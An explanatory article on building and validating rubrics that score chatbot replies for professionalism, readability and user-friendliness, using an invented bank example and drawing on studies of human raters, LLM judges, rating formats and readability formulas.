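# Scoring chatbot replies for professionalism, readability and user-friendliness, and validating the scores against human raters

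## What a rubric with separate scores is, and what it means to validate one

A rubric is a written set of definitions, scales and instructions for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers and researchers use them to score the replies of chatbots, programs that answer people in ordinary language. Most questions put to a chatbot have no single right answer, so somebody has to judge how good the reply is, and the rubric defines "good". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a rubric as an instrument with criteria for several dimensions and levels of quality. A dimension is one quality of a reply that receives its own score, such as professionalism, readability or user-friendliness. Validating a rubric means gathering evidence that its scores measure the qualities they are named after, for example that people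 can easily read the replies that score 4 for readability.

Suppose a customer on holiday abroad asks a bank's chatbot why the bank declined a card payment and what to do now. The three invented replies below give the same explanation and advice, each in just over fifty words.

> Reply A. Our fraud-prevention system declined the transaction upon identifying a payment originating outside your customary geographical area. Verification of the transaction within the mobile application will restore authorisation, following which you may reattempt the payment. Should the difficulty persist, please contact our representatives via the telephone number on the reverse of the card.

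> Reply B. Oh no, what a pain! We saw a payment from abroad and hit the brakes, just in case. Easy fix though! Pop open the app, tap "Yes, that was me" and try your card again. Still no luck? Give us a shout on the number on the back of your card!

> Reply C. I am sorry about the trouble with your card. We stopped the payment because it came from a new country. Please open the app, confirm that the payment was yours and try again. If it still does not work, call the number on the back of your card and we will help.

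Reply A is formal and dense, B is chatty and simple, and C is plain and courteous.

### One score or several

A rater is the person or model that assigns the scores. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall mark, and with an analytic rubric, a separate score for each dimension. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, takes both terms from educational assessment and adds the atomic rubric, which breaks quality into yes-or-no checks ("Does the reply tell the customer how to unblock the card?"). HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has 48,562 such checks, all written by physicians.

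Imagine that one rater scores the bank's replies from 1 to 5 as follows. The numbers are made up.

| Reply | Professionalism | Readability | User-friendliness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

A and B have the same mediocre mean score, but the bank can see from the separate scores that A needs shorter words and B needs a more serious tone.

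A reply can get a perfect overall score and still fall short on parts of the request. For *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) wrote 30 requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents. Each request had eight parts, such as its purpose, its audience and the method to use. Peng deleted one part at a time, gave the requests to six language models, and had one of the six score every output twice, once overall from 1 to 5 and once part by part against the complete request. It gave full marks overall to 25.7% of the Chinese outputs and 58.6% of the English ones despite a measurable shortfall on the parts. One business analysis got a 5 although it used neither of the two analytical methods named in the complete request.

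Peng created these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often they occur in everyday replies. A check with two human raters partly supports the same finding. They gave 25 of the flawed outputs a mean score of 3.12, where the model had given 5. But they were stricter than the model in general, giving only 3.90 to outputs it had rated highly on both counts, so the faults account for about 0.8 of a point.

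Separate scores also help when a developer compares two versions of a system. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) scored how two versions of a chatbot recover from their own errors, on nine sub-scores that add up to 45. In one of four contexts the total rose from 25 to 35 while the score for natural tone fell from 4 to 3. In another it rose from 21 to 31, with the same fall in natural tone. A developer who watched only the total would miss that the better version had begun to sound stiffer. (Or perhaps it hadn't: a one-point drop could be a rater's whim, which is one reason to test the scores before acting on them.)

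A mean lets a high score offset a low one, but some failures should not be offset, so a rubric also needs minimum standards. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services by chat. They put safety in a separate layer, along with matters such as correct prices and noticing when a customer has refused. A serious failure in that layer blocks release, whatever the quality scores are. The bank could use a milder rule and require at least a 3 on every dimension. That rule rejects both A and B, even though each has a mean of exactly 3.

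Splitting the score also has drawbacks. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a 2026 result in which holistic judges with detailed rubrics did better than judges working through atomic checks, on tasks where completeness matters. A rater who checks small items one by one can overlook what the whole reply leaves out. Separate scores also miss any quality that has no dimension. The three dimensions in the table all concern manner, so a version of reply C that sent the customer to the wrong menu in the app could still receive the same scores of 4, 5 and 5.

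### The parts of a rubric

Each dimension needs a name, a definition, a scale and anchors.

A criterion's name alone does little to define what is being scored. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and found more than 27 criteria. Only a few papers used exactly the same set. One paper used "readability" to mean grammatical correctness. All three bank replies are grammatical, so under that definition they would all get the same top score, and the scores would not reflect the difference a customer notices first.

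The scale is the range of scores that a rater may give. If it is loosely defined, raters can mean different things by the same score. In a 2025 competition on scoring conversations, relevance could be scored from 0 to 100 in the training data, yet most of the human scores lay between 6 and 10, as Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. The range in the test data was 1 to 10. Presumably many of the annotators had a ten-point scale in mind, so an 8 from one of them meant "good" even though it was a very low score on the official range.

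An anchor describes what a reply must be like to earn a given point on the scale. Many rubrics have no anchors. For the dimension "trust", Elizabeth and colleagues told a model that a trustworthy chatbot seems sincere, reliable and honest, and asked for a score from 0 to 5. The model had to work out for itself what separates a 3 from a 4. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, does describe the points. A 1 is "very poor" and means that the chatbot fails to meet the user's needs. That helps, but it is so general that it would fit almost any dimension. A more specific anchor for a 2 in readability might be "The customer has to reread at least one sentence to find out what to do next." A rater can check whether reply A fits that description.

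### People, formulas and language models as scorers

Human raters are the obvious choice for checking the scores, because these qualities depend on how people experience the text. In *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a copyeditor scored texts from two chatbots, one of them built for Historic England, the public body that looks after England's historic sites. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered readability, clarity, professional tone and other points. A copyeditor has the right training, but with only one rater, nobody can tell how much the scores reflect the texts and how much they reflect that person's taste. Validation therefore uses a panel, a group of human raters whose scores serve as the standard.

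A text formula computes a score from countable features. The best known, the Flesch formulas, use sentence length and syllables per word. *ExecRubrics* (2026) builds them into a rubric that runs as computer code. If the user's question contains a phrase such as "explain simply", the reply earns four points when its Flesch reading ease is at least 50 or its estimated school grade is 8 or lower. The formula is free and gives the same answer every time. But it does not measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence of reply C would not change its Flesch scores.

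An LLM judge is a language model prompted with a rubric to score replies. The prompt usually gives the model a role, the dimensions with their definitions, the scale, the text to be scored and the answer format. *ChatChecker*, for instance, casts the model as an expert in evaluating dialogue systems, turns each dimension into a question and asks for a reason with every score. LLM judges are popular because they can score thousands of replies much faster than a human panel, but their scores still need to be checked. Scores from the small models that Elizabeth and colleagues prompted correlated only modestly with human scores, though larger and newer models may well do better. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) complain in *LLJ Cards*, a guide to using LLM judges, that people often assume earlier studies have already validated the judge and use it for new tasks without a fresh check.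 A judge that works for news summaries may not be able to tell whether a bank's reply is professional.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters and occasions. If one rater gives reply A a 5 for professionalism and another gives it a 2, or the same rater gives it a 5 on Monday and a 2 on Friday, the score is unreliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the quality it names. Both ideas come from educational and psychological testing. The main reference work in that field is the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and its 2014 edition is free to download.

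Scores are valid for a particular interpretation and use. A professionalism score that works well for a bank's letters may work badly for its chat window, where customers expect a lighter tone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for validity, including whether a measure covers all the relevant aspects of the concept, correlates with other measures of the same thing, and predicts what it should.

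Validity needs some reliability, because scores that vary at random cannot measure anything well, but a reliable score can still be invalid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare this to a thermometer fixed at one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence, and edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed how far the claim reached, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict after about 94% of the wording-only edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

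Raters can also agree closely while measuring the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own experiment in which three language-model agents plan a trip. He had given the booking agent a wrong destination. An LLM judge counted "hallucinations", meaning false statements, by flagging anything in the agents' messages that was incompatible with six known facts. The rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when every agent could read the others' full messages, so the error seemed to be spreading through the team.

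But the judge also flagged messages in which an agent had caught an error, such as "the booking record names one city and the task names another." So Rodrigues had three judges from three vendors relabel 1,832 saved outputs, noting whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself or only attributed it to another source. When he counted every mention of a wrong value, the new judges agreed well with the old one (a kappa of 0.708, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and reproduced most of the rise, about 0.20. When he counted only the wrong values that agents asserted themselves, the change was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it.

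The new labels also come from models, with human labels still to follow, and a later batch of trials gave a small rise of 0.016 under one way of counting, so some spread of the error remains possible. Even so, the first score has a clear flaw. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish the concept someone wants to measure, the criteria that stand in for it, and the resulting scores. Here the judges correctly applied the criterion "mentions a wrong value", but the concept was "says something false", and more agreement among judges could not have fixed that mismatch. A bank's panel could go wrong in the same way. If all its raters mistake long words for professionalism, they will agree that reply A is the most professional of the three, but their agreement won't show whether customers see it that way.

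### The claims a validation has to support

For a rubric like the bank's, the case for the scores rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Several people who score the same replies independently should give similar scores on every dimension, and agree more than they would by chance. In the study by Peng, the two human raters' overall scores had a kappa of 0.006, which is almost no better than chance. Their part-by-part scores agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.478.

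Separate scores for three dimensions are useful only if the dimensions are distinct. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), which studies the writing of language learners, found that human scores for separate aspects correlate highly with the overall score. Models asked only for an overall score sometimes tracked the human scores for an aspect better than models asked about that aspect. The human scores may correlate because good writers are good at most aspects of writing, or because raters let one general impression influence all their scores, which is called the halo effect. Replies such as A and B, which should score high on one dimension and low on another, can help distinguish these explanations.

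One way to validate a rubric is to check whether its scores predict something users care about. Chen and colleagues' study of matchmaking sales had an LLM judge score 60 conversations by human sales agents on seven dimensions, and compared the scores with whether the customer went on to pay. Scores for finding out what the customer needs correlated with payment at 0.37 and scores for good pacing at 0.35, but scores for remembering earlier parts of the conversation correlated at only 0.02. Payment is what the seller cares about, so a better test for the bank would be whether customers get their card working again and whether they still have to phone.

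The last claim is that any automatic scorer reproduces the human scores on each dimension. Matching the average human score is too weak a test of this. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a model's scores for essay content were on average only 0.18 above the human ones, but agreement on individual essays was low, at 0.391 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The claim also depends on the other three, because if the human panel mistakes long words for professionalism, a scorer that copies the panel will make the same mistake and put reply A first every time.

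## Defining professionalism, readability and user-friendliness, and writing their scales

Professionalism, readability and user-friendliness each have more than one meaning, so a rubric designer has to choose one meaning for each dimension and write anchors that keep raters using it. Designers of published rubrics have made quite different choices.

### Professionalism

A bank clerk can be professional in at least three ways: by knowing the job well (competence), by speaking in a suitably formal style (which linguists call register), and by treating people properly, for instance by staying polite with a customer who shouts (conduct). A chatbot reply can have one of these qualities without the others. Reply A has the register of a bank letter but contains no apology. Reply B gives equally sound advice, but not in the register most people expect from their bank.

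Liang and Li's list of criteria from chatbot papers does not include professionalism, probably because those papers dealt with bots for casual chat. The closest criterion is "appropriateness", which the papers used for a general impression of the reply.

Li, Shi and Chai (2025), in *AI Chatbots as Professional Service Agents*, built a chatbot that answers eye patients' questions in the role of a doctor. For them, a professional agent answers the question and also pursues the aims of the profession, such as encouraging healthy habits. This is close to competence, but they have no score for professionalism. They scored fluency, coherence, naturalness, empathy and patient-centricity from 1 to 4. An "overly formal" tone is a reason to give only a 2 for naturalness, so Reply A would lose points for wording that a bank might call professional.

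*Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric* (Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for ChatGPT's answers to questions about a university. Its 15 criteria were merged from 37 in earlier research. They cover all three meanings of professionalism, although professionalism is not itself a criterion. Competence falls mainly under accuracy. Conduct falls under politeness, which covers greeting users politely, not blaming them, and showing empathy when they complain. Register falls under personalisation, which includes choosing a formal or informal style to suit the user.

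The designer of a professionalism score has to pick one of these meanings and either score the others separately or leave them out. Competence is the easiest to remove, because raters can't judge it without knowing the facts, and people who do know them can score accuracy separately. The choice between register and conduct depends on what worries the organisation. A complaints department might care most about conduct. If the bank chooses register because it fears sounding flippant about people's money, it could define professionalism as how well the wording would suit a formal letter from the bank to a customer.

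The letter gives every rater the same point of comparison. A bank that prefers a lighter tone for chat could choose a different one, such as a good clerk talking to a customer at the counter. Reply C would then probably score higher than reply A.

### Readability

Liang and Li compared how dictionaries, education and linguistics papers, and chatbot papers define each criterion. They defined readability as being easy to understand and recommended it for all chatbots, along with relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness. They preferred readability to fluency, which was far more popular, because fluency describes a speaker's ability rather than a single reply. Nearly half of the papers that scored fluency were actually scoring grammar or naturalness. They also saw no need for people to score grammar, since software can check it.

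Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, used almost the same definition for a chatbot that answers employees' questions at the software company SAP. They added that complex sentences, jargon and convoluted explanations should lower the score, which helps raters know what to look for.

The definition leaves open whether layout counts. A long reply in plain words and short sentences can still be tiring to read if it puts eight steps in one paragraph. Designers disagree even about which layout is good. Li and colleagues require a reply "without listing ideas" for their top score in patient-centricity, since doctors don't talk in bullet points, but a customer following instructions on a phone may well prefer a numbered list. For replies of about fifty words, layout hardly matters and the bank can leave it out. For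 longer replies, a separate yes/no question such as "Does each step start on a new line?" would keep layout out of the readability score.

A definition of readability also needs to mention meaning, because a text can be easy to read and still make no sense. *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, reports an experiment at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in which people judged eight texts on ten criteria. It defined readability as "the ease with which a text can be read" and had a separate criterion for understandability. One text was a failed output that consisted of the letters A to E, each followed by a full stop. Five people rated it from 1 to 5, and its mean score was 1.0 for understandability but 2.6 for readability. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell readability from fluency, or understandability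 from comprehensibility, although they were given written definitions of all four.

Finally, readability depends on who is reading, and readability formulas don't account for this. A phrase like "restore authorisation" is easy for a bank employee but hard for many customers. The bank could therefore define readability as how easily a customer who is fluent in everyday English, but knows nothing about banking, understands the reply on first reading.

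### User-friendliness

A friendly reply can mean one that is easy to act on or one that is warm. One invented answer to the customer with the blocked card is warm but doesn't help: "We're so sorry, that must be really stressful! Do get in touch if there's anything we can do." Another solves the problem without any warmth: "Open the app. Tap 'Yes, that was me'. Try the card again." If raters are given only the heading "user-friendliness", with no definition, they could reasonably put either answer first.

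Li and colleagues combine the two meanings in patient-centricity. Their top anchor calls for approachable language and a conversational tone, and also for practical advice that fits the patient's situation. Afzal and colleagues have a score called usability, which one expert in human resources gave to each answer alongside a score for readability. The answers came from three models:

| Model | Readability (1 to 5) | Usability (1 to 5) |
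|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.76 | 4.11 |
| ChatGPT | 4.31 | 3.32 |
| LongT5 | 4.02 | 2.59 |

Usability was lower than readability for every model, by as much as 1.4 points, so the expert evidently found many answers easy to understand but not very useful. Because there was only one expert, the size of the gap could reflect personal taste. An LLM judge that scored the same dimensions rated ChatGPT higher for usability (4.67) than for readability (4.26). The judge may have been lenient, or it may have applied a different definition of "usability" from the expert's.

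Software designers use a third meaning, how easy a whole system is to use, and measure it with standard questionnaires. Lumbantoruan and colleagues used one of the best known, the System Usability Scale, in which people rate ten statements about a system to produce a score from 0 to 100. Because the scale is designed for any kind of software and rates the whole system rather than the reply, they kept usability out of the reply scores. They describe usability in terms of the interface and layout, the instructions for using the chatbot, and the number of steps it takes to get an answer.

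A chatbot can score well for usability even when its answers miss the point of a question. The 75 students in the study gave the chatbot a mean of 81 out of 100 for usability. But on one of the three questions about relevance, they gave its answers a mean of only 2.32 out of 4, and 22 of them gave the lowest possible score. A bank could use a usability questionnaire alongside its rubric to find out whether customers can easily find the chat window and type into it. But the questionnaire covers the whole system, so it cannot be used to score reply C alone, and a low score would not show the bank which replies to rewrite.

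In a rubric that scores replies, "user-friendliness" can mean either how easy a reply is to act on or how warm it is. The bank chooses the first meaning because the customer abroad needs a working card more than sympathy. It can define user-friendliness as how easily the customer can carry out the next steps using only the reply. If the bank also cares about warmth, it should add a separate dimension for it. It might also rename user-friendliness "ease of acting", since many raters will take "user-friendliness" to mean warmth whatever the definition is.

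### Common faults in items and anchors

A clear definition can still lead to a poor item, meaning a single question or scale that a rater fills in. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write rubrics, and includes a rubric for judging rubrics, assembled from earlier research. Its three criteria are whether each criterion measures something essential and separate, whether raters can tell neighbouring levels apart, and whether the wording describes things a rater can observe. Most faults in published chatbot rubrics are failures to meet one of these three criteria.

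The most familiar mistake is to put two qualities in one item, such as "empathy and professionalism". Suppose reply A is formal but shows no sympathy, and reply B is sympathetic but too casual. A rater could reasonably give both a 3, which would hide the difference just as an overall mark would. The word "and" makes many of these items easy to spot, but not all. For example, Popp and colleagues told their participants that readability also depends on how well a text engages its readers, so a clear but dull text had no obvious score.

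Instructions can also cause a single score to mix several qualities. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked people whether a language model's contribution was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. A "no" could mean that it was too wordy, incoherent, rude, wrong in tone or unhelpful. That may be good enough for a quick check, but it doesn't show which problem the rater found. In a separate item, people scored from 1 to 5 how closely the content matched a version written by a person, with instructions to give unreadable text a 3. A 3 therefore meant either "some overlap" or "impossible to tell". An option such as "cannot judge" would have separated these two meanings.

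The reverse fault is to count one quality twice. Bai and colleagues reserve their top level for rubrics in which "a single piece of evidence can only be scored under one criterion". The rubric by Li and colleagues does not meet that standard, because an overly formal reply can fall to 2 for naturalness and to 1 for patient-centricity. If somebody added up the five scores, for a maximum of 20, a reply could lose up to five points for formality alone, but only three for bad grammar under fluency, the dimension meant for grammar. The designers probably did not intend to penalise formality more than bad grammar. Double counting also makes the scores on two dimensions rise and fall together, so the dimensions look related even if the underlying qualities are not.

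The third fault is an anchor that uses only words like "good". Afzal and colleagues gave one of their LLM judges a five-point scale on which 3 meant an "acceptable" match with the description of readability, 4 a "good" match and 5 an "excellent" one. Two raters who agree about a reply can still score it differently if they disagree about what counts as "good". An anchor works better if it describes a feature of the reply or the effect it would have on the reader.

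A subtler problem with longer anchors is that each level can describe a different quality. In the scale for patient-centricity, a 3 may lack practical detail, a 2 may contain too much technical detail, and a 1 is overly formal or academic. A reply that is overly formal but practical and free of technical detail has no clear score. The levels should describe different amounts of the same quality.

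Some otherwise sound scales have a top level that is too easy to reach. Li and colleagues tested six prompting methods on both of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and all twelve combinations scored a perfect 4.00 for fluency. Current models almost always write grammatical English, so a scale whose top level requires little more than that will rarely distinguish between replies.

The same study shows why using a rubric to improve a chatbot can make its scores misleading. Some of the chatbot's instructions, including the one about not listing ideas, repeat the scoring guide nearly word for word. With these instructions added, GPT-4's mean score rose from 2.10 to 3.55 for empathy and from 2.90 to 3.80 for patient-centricity. The replies may have improved, but the judge, also GPT-4, was checking for features the chatbot had been told to produce. The study had only ten test questions and no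 human raters, so it cannot show whether patients would notice a difference.

### Choosing a rating format

A rater can score a reply from 1 to 5, answer yes/no questions about it, or pick the better of two replies. Popp and colleagues compared these formats. They took a short passage about listening tests from their organisation's intranet and had four language models explain why people conduct such tests. Each model wrote twenty answers, and the researchers kept one of the best and one of the worst from each model, for a total of eight texts.

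Twenty people took part, five for each of four methods. The first group rated every text from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The second answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the text met each criterion. The third saw the texts in pairs and chose the better one on each criterion. The fourth saw four texts at a time and picked the best and the worst, but only for honesty and comprehensibility. The researchers also collected spoken and written comments from everyone and compared these as two further methods.

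The researchers timed each group. They used the differences between the texts to estimate how many people a proper study would need to tell the eight texts apart, and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes/no | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
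| Pairs | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

The times are believable as a rough guide. Comparing every pair is slow because *n* texts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight texts and 4,950 for a hundred. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious, and some began to skim.

The estimates of how many people are needed are much less reliable. They are based on five people per method and on texts that differed enormously. Besides the five letters, the "worst" texts included one that just repeated the same phrase. Thirteen people may be plenty to show that such a text is worse than a proper answer, but telling reply B from reply C would surely take more. The study also did not test whether people would give the same scores again.

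The choice of method affected the results as well. GPT-4 had the best total under all four methods, but the order of the other models changed. Mistral came last under three methods and second when people picked the best and worst of four. (The paper's text puts it last throughout, which its own totals contradict.)

A yes/no question can miss differences in readability. All five people in the yes/no group answered "yes" for five of the eight texts, but the same five texts had means from 4.2 to 5.0 on the 1-to-5 scale. Some of those differences may be noise because there were so few raters, but the yes/no answers could not have shown them even if they were real. Two of the five people in the yes/no group said they wanted a "partly" option.

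Subasic and colleagues at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, found cases where fewer levels work better. They hired professional script writers to write conversations, such as one in which a customer tries to cancel a subscription. Language models then wrote their own versions of single turns, and five people compared each version with the original. A scale from 1 to 5 worked for similarity of content. People in a pilot study found five levels confusing for similarity of style, so the researchers reduced them to three, with the values 1, 3 and 5. They settled on yes or no for whether a turn was reasonable, because people struggled to say which of two reasonable turns was more reasonable. Nearly every turn then passed, with every model scoring well above 80% of the maximum, and the researchers came to treat this item as a basic check.

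They also had an LLM judge compare the turns, once with yes/no answers and once on a scale from 1 to 5, and correlated its answers with the human scores. On their own conversations, called UPHELD, the yes/no answers correlated more strongly for both content (0.40 against 0.26) and style (0.35 against 0.24). For content, yes/no answers also did better on a second collection of conversations (0.57 against 0.39) but worse on a third (0.32 against 0.41).

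When all five people gave the same score, the yes/no judge matched them 93% of the time and the five-point judge 63%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

The wording of the prompts differed too. The plain yes/no prompt asked whether the turn contained the same information, while a version that also required an explanation asked whether the turn seemed natural and human. The second version's correlation for content was only 0.23, but the drop may be due to the different question rather than the explanation. A comparison of formats needs to keep the question the same. These results also come from an LLM judge, so they don't show that people should use yes/no questions too.

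Wording can be more or less formal and more or less clear, so a scale from 1 to 5 suits the bank's ratings of professionalism, readability and user-friendliness. A yes/no question suits a fact, such as whether the reply sends the customer to the right menu. Comparing replies in pairs can help the bank choose between two versions of its chatbot, though the preferred version may still not be good enough to use.

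### A rubric for the bank

The rubric below uses the three definitions and describes levels 1, 3 and 5. Raters give a 2 or a 4 to replies that fall between two descriptions.

| Dimension | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism: how well would the wording suit a formal letter from the bank? | The wording makes light of the customer's problem, for example with a joke. | Most sentences would suit a formal letter, but at least one is too chatty. | Every sentence would suit a formal letter as it stands. |
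| Readability: how easily does a customer who is fluent in English, but knows nothing about banking, understand the reply? | Even after rereading, the customer cannot tell what the reply means. | The customer has to reread part of the explanation, but understands at once what to do. | The customer understands every sentence at first reading, without pausing. |
| User-friendliness: how easily can the customer carry out the next steps with only the reply to go on? | The customer cannot work out any useful step from the reply. | The customer knows which steps to take, but has to work out how to do one of them. | The customer knows how to do every step and has nothing left to work out. |

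Raters also need to know what to ignore. For professionalism, they should ignore whether the advice is correct and whether the reply apologises. For readability, they should ignore tone. For user-friendliness, they should ignore warmth, as well as difficult words, which they have already counted under readability. If a sentence is hard to read, they should put it into plain words before asking what is missing.

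Reply A gets a 5 for professionalism because every sentence could go into a letter unchanged. It gets a 2 for readability because most customers would have to read "Verification of the transaction within the mobile application will restore authorisation" twice to find out what to do. They would then know roughly what it means, which keeps the reply above a 1.

The reply also gets a 2 for user-friendliness. The rater has to be careful not to penalize the same long words again. Even reworded in plain English as "Your card will work again after a check in the app," the reply doesn't tell the customer what the check involves or who does it, so the customer might simply wait for the bank to do it. These two gaps keep the reply from getting a 3, which allows only one.

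Reply B gets a 2 for professionalism. "What a pain!", "hit the brakes" and "Give us a shout" would look odd in a letter from a bank, and almost every sentence in the reply would need changing. It does not get a 1 because it does not joke about the problem. It gets a 5 for readability because its sentences are short and its words are common, but that score depends on the reader named in the definition. Someone who learned English as an adult might stumble over "hit the brakes", so a bank with many such customers should name them in the definition and expect a lower score. B also gets a 5 for user-friendliness because it quotes the words the customer has to tap, "Yes, that was me", and explains what to do if the card still fails.

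Reply C gets a 4 for professionalism because "the trouble with your card" is a little looser than a formal letter, though none of the reply is chatty. It also gets a 4 for readability. No sentence needs a second reading, but a customer may pause at "a new country" and wonder who it is new to. It gets only a 3 for user-friendliness. The steps are clear and in the right order, but the customer has to find out where in the app to "confirm that the payment was yours".

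| Reply | Professionalism | Readability | User-friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |

These scores differ from the made-up ones in the first section, where the rater had no definitions or anchors. That rater gave C a 5 for user-friendliness and B only a 3, as someone might who took the word to mean courtesy. Under the bank's definition, B scores higher than C for user-friendliness and now has the highest mean of the three, at 4.0 against 3.7 for C. But C is still the only one that scores at least 3 on every dimension.

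Defining professionalism differently would matter just as much. If the bank had defined it as conduct, C would probably have come first, because it contains an apology and an offer of help, while A contains no apology.

Before a panel uses the rubric, a few people should try it on some real replies and talk through their scores. Popp and colleagues found that participants often needed a supervisor to explain the task or the criteria, even though the researchers had tested their questionnaires several times. Spoken comments also revealed more than written ones, which people rarely offered without a reminder. The trial will probably change the rubric. Bai and colleagues cite research in which evaluators added, split and revised their criteria as they saw more outputs. If the rubric does change, the raters should score the earlier replies again, because a reply that earned a 3 under the old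 anchors may earn a different score under the new ones.

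## Measuring readability with formulas, ratings and comprehension tests

Of the bank's three dimensions, only readability had automatic scores long before language models. The first readability formulas are about a century old, and developers still use such formulas to score chatbot replies. The alternatives are to ask people how easy a reply is to read, or to ask them questions about it and count the right answers. These methods can produce different results for the same reply.

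### The Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948. In 1975, researchers working for the US Navy produced a version that gives a US school grade, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level. The Navy wanted to check its technical material, and some US states later used the formulas to set rules for documents such as insurance policies, as Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Readability Reconsidered*. The two formulas are:

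Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Easy texts have a high Reading Ease and a low grade. Grade 6 is for children of 11 or 12.

A 100-word reply with 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9 = 59.6, and its grade level is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9. Splitting the reply into 10 sentences without changing the words raises its Reading Ease to 206.835 − 10.15 − 126.9 = 69.8 and lowers its grade level to 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 6.0. Adding five full stops therefore reduces the estimated schooling a reader needs by about four years.

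Shortening sentences lowers the grade, but the reader may not notice any improvement, because the hard words are still there and anything the writer forgot to explain is still missing. Shorter sentences do help when the original was tangled, but splitting a sentence can also remove the link between its ideas. Reply C contains the sentence "We stopped the payment because it came from a new country." Changing it to "We stopped the payment. It came from a new country" lowers the grade from 3.7 to 0.5, but the customer then has to guess that the country was the reason.

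Syllable count is only a rough guide to a word's difficulty. Hardly anyone has trouble with "telephone", which has three syllables, but many customers have never come across the shorter word "lien".

For the bank's three replies, the formulas give these results:

| Reply | Reading Ease | Grade | Readability score from the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 17.0 | 2 |
| B | 104 | 0.9 | 5 |
| C | 91 | 3.8 | 4 |

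The replies rank in the same order as under the rubric, so a bank that only wanted to catch replies like A could rely on these scores alone. The exact scores are less reliable. Few six-year-olds could follow reply B, despite its grade. Reply C lost a point under the rubric because a customer might wonder what "a new country" means. No formula could detect that problem, because the phrase is just three short words.

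Layout can also distort formula scores. If a reply lists five steps of eight words each, with no full stops, software that ignores line breaks counts one 40-word sentence instead of five 8-word sentences. This adds about 12.5 grades (0.39 × 32). Chatbots often write lists, so anyone who uses a formula should first check how the software splits lists into sentences.

Other formulas use different features. The Dale-Chall formula counts words missing from a list of about 3,000 familiar ones. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compared biomedical texts simplified by a human and by two language models, Mistral and Qwen. The human version was the easiest by Dale-Chall, scoring grade 9.4 against about 12.3 for the models' versions. It was the hardest by Flesch-Kincaid, scoring grade 12.7 against 11.8 and 11.5. Perhaps the human used more familiar words in longer sentences. A developer who chooses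 the formula after seeing the results can therefore determine which version ranks as most readable.

### Comparing the scores with human judgments

Researchers mostly check plain-language summaries, which explain scientific papers to general readers, with the Flesch-Kincaid grade. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) tested whether the grade matches readers' judgments. They compared scores from eight formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries for reading ease, on a scale of 1 to 5. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. The best formula, Dale-Chall, reached 0.37, and the best language model reached 0.56. The correlations are rough because there were only 60 summaries, but every language model had a higher correlation than every formula.

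One of the summaries describes a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome". Most of the formulas put the summary at college level or higher, yet readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5. It immediately defines the term as "a very serious lung disease", which probably made it easier to understand, but the formulas don't take definitions into account.

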